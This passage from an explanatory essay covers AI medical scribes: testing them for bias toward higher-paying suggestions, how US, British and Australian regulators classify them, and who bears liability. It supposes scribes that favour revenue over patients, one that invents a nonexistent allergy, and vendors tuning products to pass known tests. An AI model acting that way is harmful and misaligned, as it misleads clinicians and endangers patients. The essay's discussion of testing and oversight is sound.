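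Two hundred pairs are enough to detect a strong bias but not a mild one. If 60% of the differences favoured the higher-paying option, a buyer would need roughly 200 differing pairs to have a good chance of detecting the bias, or about 1,300 pairs in all at the same rate of disagreement. The buyer should also repeat the test with new cases after major updates, since a vendor could tune its product to pass a test it had seen.

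A hospital that profits from biased suggestions has little reason to look for them, so an independent body should run the test or at least publish the results. No one appears to have published such a test of an ambient assistant.

### When a scribe becomes a medical device

Regulators already check these products, but only if they count as medical devices. In Britain and Australia, whether a product counts depends mainly on what its manufacturer intends it to do, as shown by its instructions, advertising and features. The table gives a simplified comparison.

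| What the assistant does | United States | Great Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a note of what people said | Probably administrative, though the boundary is unclear | Not a device | Not a device |
| Suggests billing codes for conditions named aloud | Generally exempt as administrative software | Not a device | Not a device |
| Suggests diagnoses to the doctor | Exempt if it meets four conditions | Device | Device, sometimes exempt from registration |
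| Orders tests without anyone's approval | Outside the exemption for decision support | Device | Device |

A note records what the doctor and patient said, so the doctor can check it from memory. A suggested diagnosis adds something new that could change the treatment, and checking it also takes medical judgment. That is why a scribe's legal status can change when it starts making suggestions, even if the microphone and the model stay the same.

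Britain's regulator, the MHRA, explains which AI scribes count as medical devices in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026. A scribe that only summarises the conversation isn't a device. One that also offers "generated insights" that include possible diagnoses is a device, even if the screen carries a warning that the insights don't replace a doctor's diagnosis. The MHRA also treats a scribe that only writes summaries as a device if its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis". Devices in class IIa or above need certification from an outside body.

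This was a change from April 2025, when NHS England said that products using generative AI to summarise would probably count as medical devices, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). Few companies seem to have agreed. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* identified 118 scribes on sale to British clinicians in November 2025, of which nine explicitly claimed to be registered in the lowest class of device. Under the new guidance, many of the others may not need to register unless they add suggestions.

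Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), has similar rules. It also treats software as a medical device if it selects or prioritises parts of a patient's record to generate suggestions. If an update adds such a function, the company must remove it, stop supplying the product until it is registered, or qualify for an exemption. An exempt product must show how it arrived at each recommendation and can't analyse information from another medical device.

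The TGA reviewed the 12 most widely used scribes in Australia. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports that eight had functions that probably made them medical devices, two needed further investigation and two were unlikely to be devices. Some suppliers may never have considered whether their products were devices. In August 2026, TGA official Tracey Duffy said the agency was moving to enforcement after finding "scope creep" and weak monitoring, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026).

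A hospital can avoid the problem by buying a product that only takes notes. Canberra Health Services recently chose a scribe that doesn't diagnose, triage or recommend treatment, as MacAndrew (2026) reports in *Canberra health service pilots Australian built AI scribe*. The contract should also stop the vendor from adding suggestions without the hospital's agreement.

### The American exemption

American law is more permissive. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, software that supports a health professional's decisions isn't a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

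- it doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or body sensors
- it works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines
- it makes recommendations to a professional without replacing or directing their judgment
- it lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't mainly rely on the software

The FDA also doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software otherwise qualifies. For example, a tool that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms and history could qualify.

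Software for urgent decisions still counts as a medical device, because the doctor probably won't have time to check its reasoning. A tool that estimates the long-term risk of heart disease may be exempt, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is not. The FDA explains that urgency worsens automation bias, which includes failing to act when the software shows no prompt.

The FDA's guidance fits live suggestions poorly because its examples concern urgent illness and don't address the pace of a conversation. A doctor may have only five seconds to consider a question about a patient's thyroid before the patient expects a reply, even though the question isn't medically urgent. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis of a version issued earlier that month, notes that the FDA hadn't defined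 "time-critical" and that the guidance doesn't mention AI directly.

The exemption also covers only suggestions to professionals. Software that makes recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device. A vendor that let patients see suggestions their doctor had dismissed might therefore face more regulation than one that showed them only to the doctor.

These rules may change. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It proposes judging them by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The agency received hundreds of comments, Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

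### What device rules don't check

Medical device regulators mainly check whether a device is safe and does what its maker claims. A reminder about stable kidney disease could easily pass because it is accurate and harms nobody directly, even if the clinic wants it for the money.

The functions most closely tied to payment tend to get the least scrutiny. Britain and Australia treat suggesting billing codes for conditions named aloud as administrative work. The FDA's examples of exempt software include alerts that recommend alternatives after a change to a formulary, the list of drugs that an insurer or hospital covers or prefers. Such an alert may serve the payer's budget as well as the patient. The FDA's guidance also doesn't cover how drug companies must label decision-support software they distribute. Other laws can punish a secret payment, as they did in the Practice Fusion case, but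 only if investigators discover it.

Medical device rules don't cover a lawyer's AI assistant. A hospital, law firm or clinic that wants to know whether its assistant serves the client will have to test it or find someone who can.

### Who should be responsible?

The vendor knows most about how the software works and can correct a fault for every customer at once. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health-care providers made this argument to the FDA. Those groups also gain if the blame falls on someone else. The vendor may not control the hospital's settings, and a small company may go out of business before a patient sues. Heavy liability could also lead vendors to add warnings to protect themselves, which would worsen alert fatigue.

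**The employer** chooses the product, decides which features to switch on and often gets the extra revenue. NHS England warns that liability may fall on the hospital trust if nobody can identify another responsible party, or if the supplier can't pay. The trust can still take legal action against the supplier. A small practice can't audit a language model, and official lists offer limited help. Suppliers certify themselves for NHS England's register, and NHS England checks only that they have completed the requirements.

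The practitioner heard the conversation and signs the note, so it is reasonable to hold them responsible for mistakes they could have noticed. The TGA goes further and expects practitioners to consider whether an update has changed what the software is for. That is a lot to expect of a family doctor when some suppliers apparently hadn't considered it themselves. Megan Prictor, in slides on Australia's options, warns that leaving scribes unregulated would place the obligations almost entirely on health professionals and patients.

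**Professional bodies** can set rules for all their members, as bar associations have done on recording clients. They could forbid members to use assistants with sponsored prompts and discipline those who do. They have little power over vendors, though. They also often act only after a complaint, and a client who never saw a sponsored prompt can't complain about it.

The fairest way to divide responsibility is probably by what each party controls, as Lange argues for developers' duties. The vendor would answer for the model and its updates, the employer for the model's settings and testing, and the practitioner for errors a careful person could have caught in the time available.

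Suppose an AI scribe adds a nonexistent aspirin allergy to a patient's note, the doctor signs it, and another doctor later withholds aspirin during the patient's heart attack. The first doctor may have been careless, the hospital may never have audited its notes, and the vendor may have known that its scribe filled gaps with guesses. The patient should be able to claim from the hospital without having to work out who was most at fault, and the hospital could then recover a share from the vendor. For this to work, their contract has to make the vendor keep records of its updates and accept liability for its errors.

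A therapist or lawyer who works alone has no employer to run tests or negotiate such a contract. Their professional body could do both for all its members. Thousands of members could split the cost of a loyalty test that one therapist couldn't afford, and each would pay very little.
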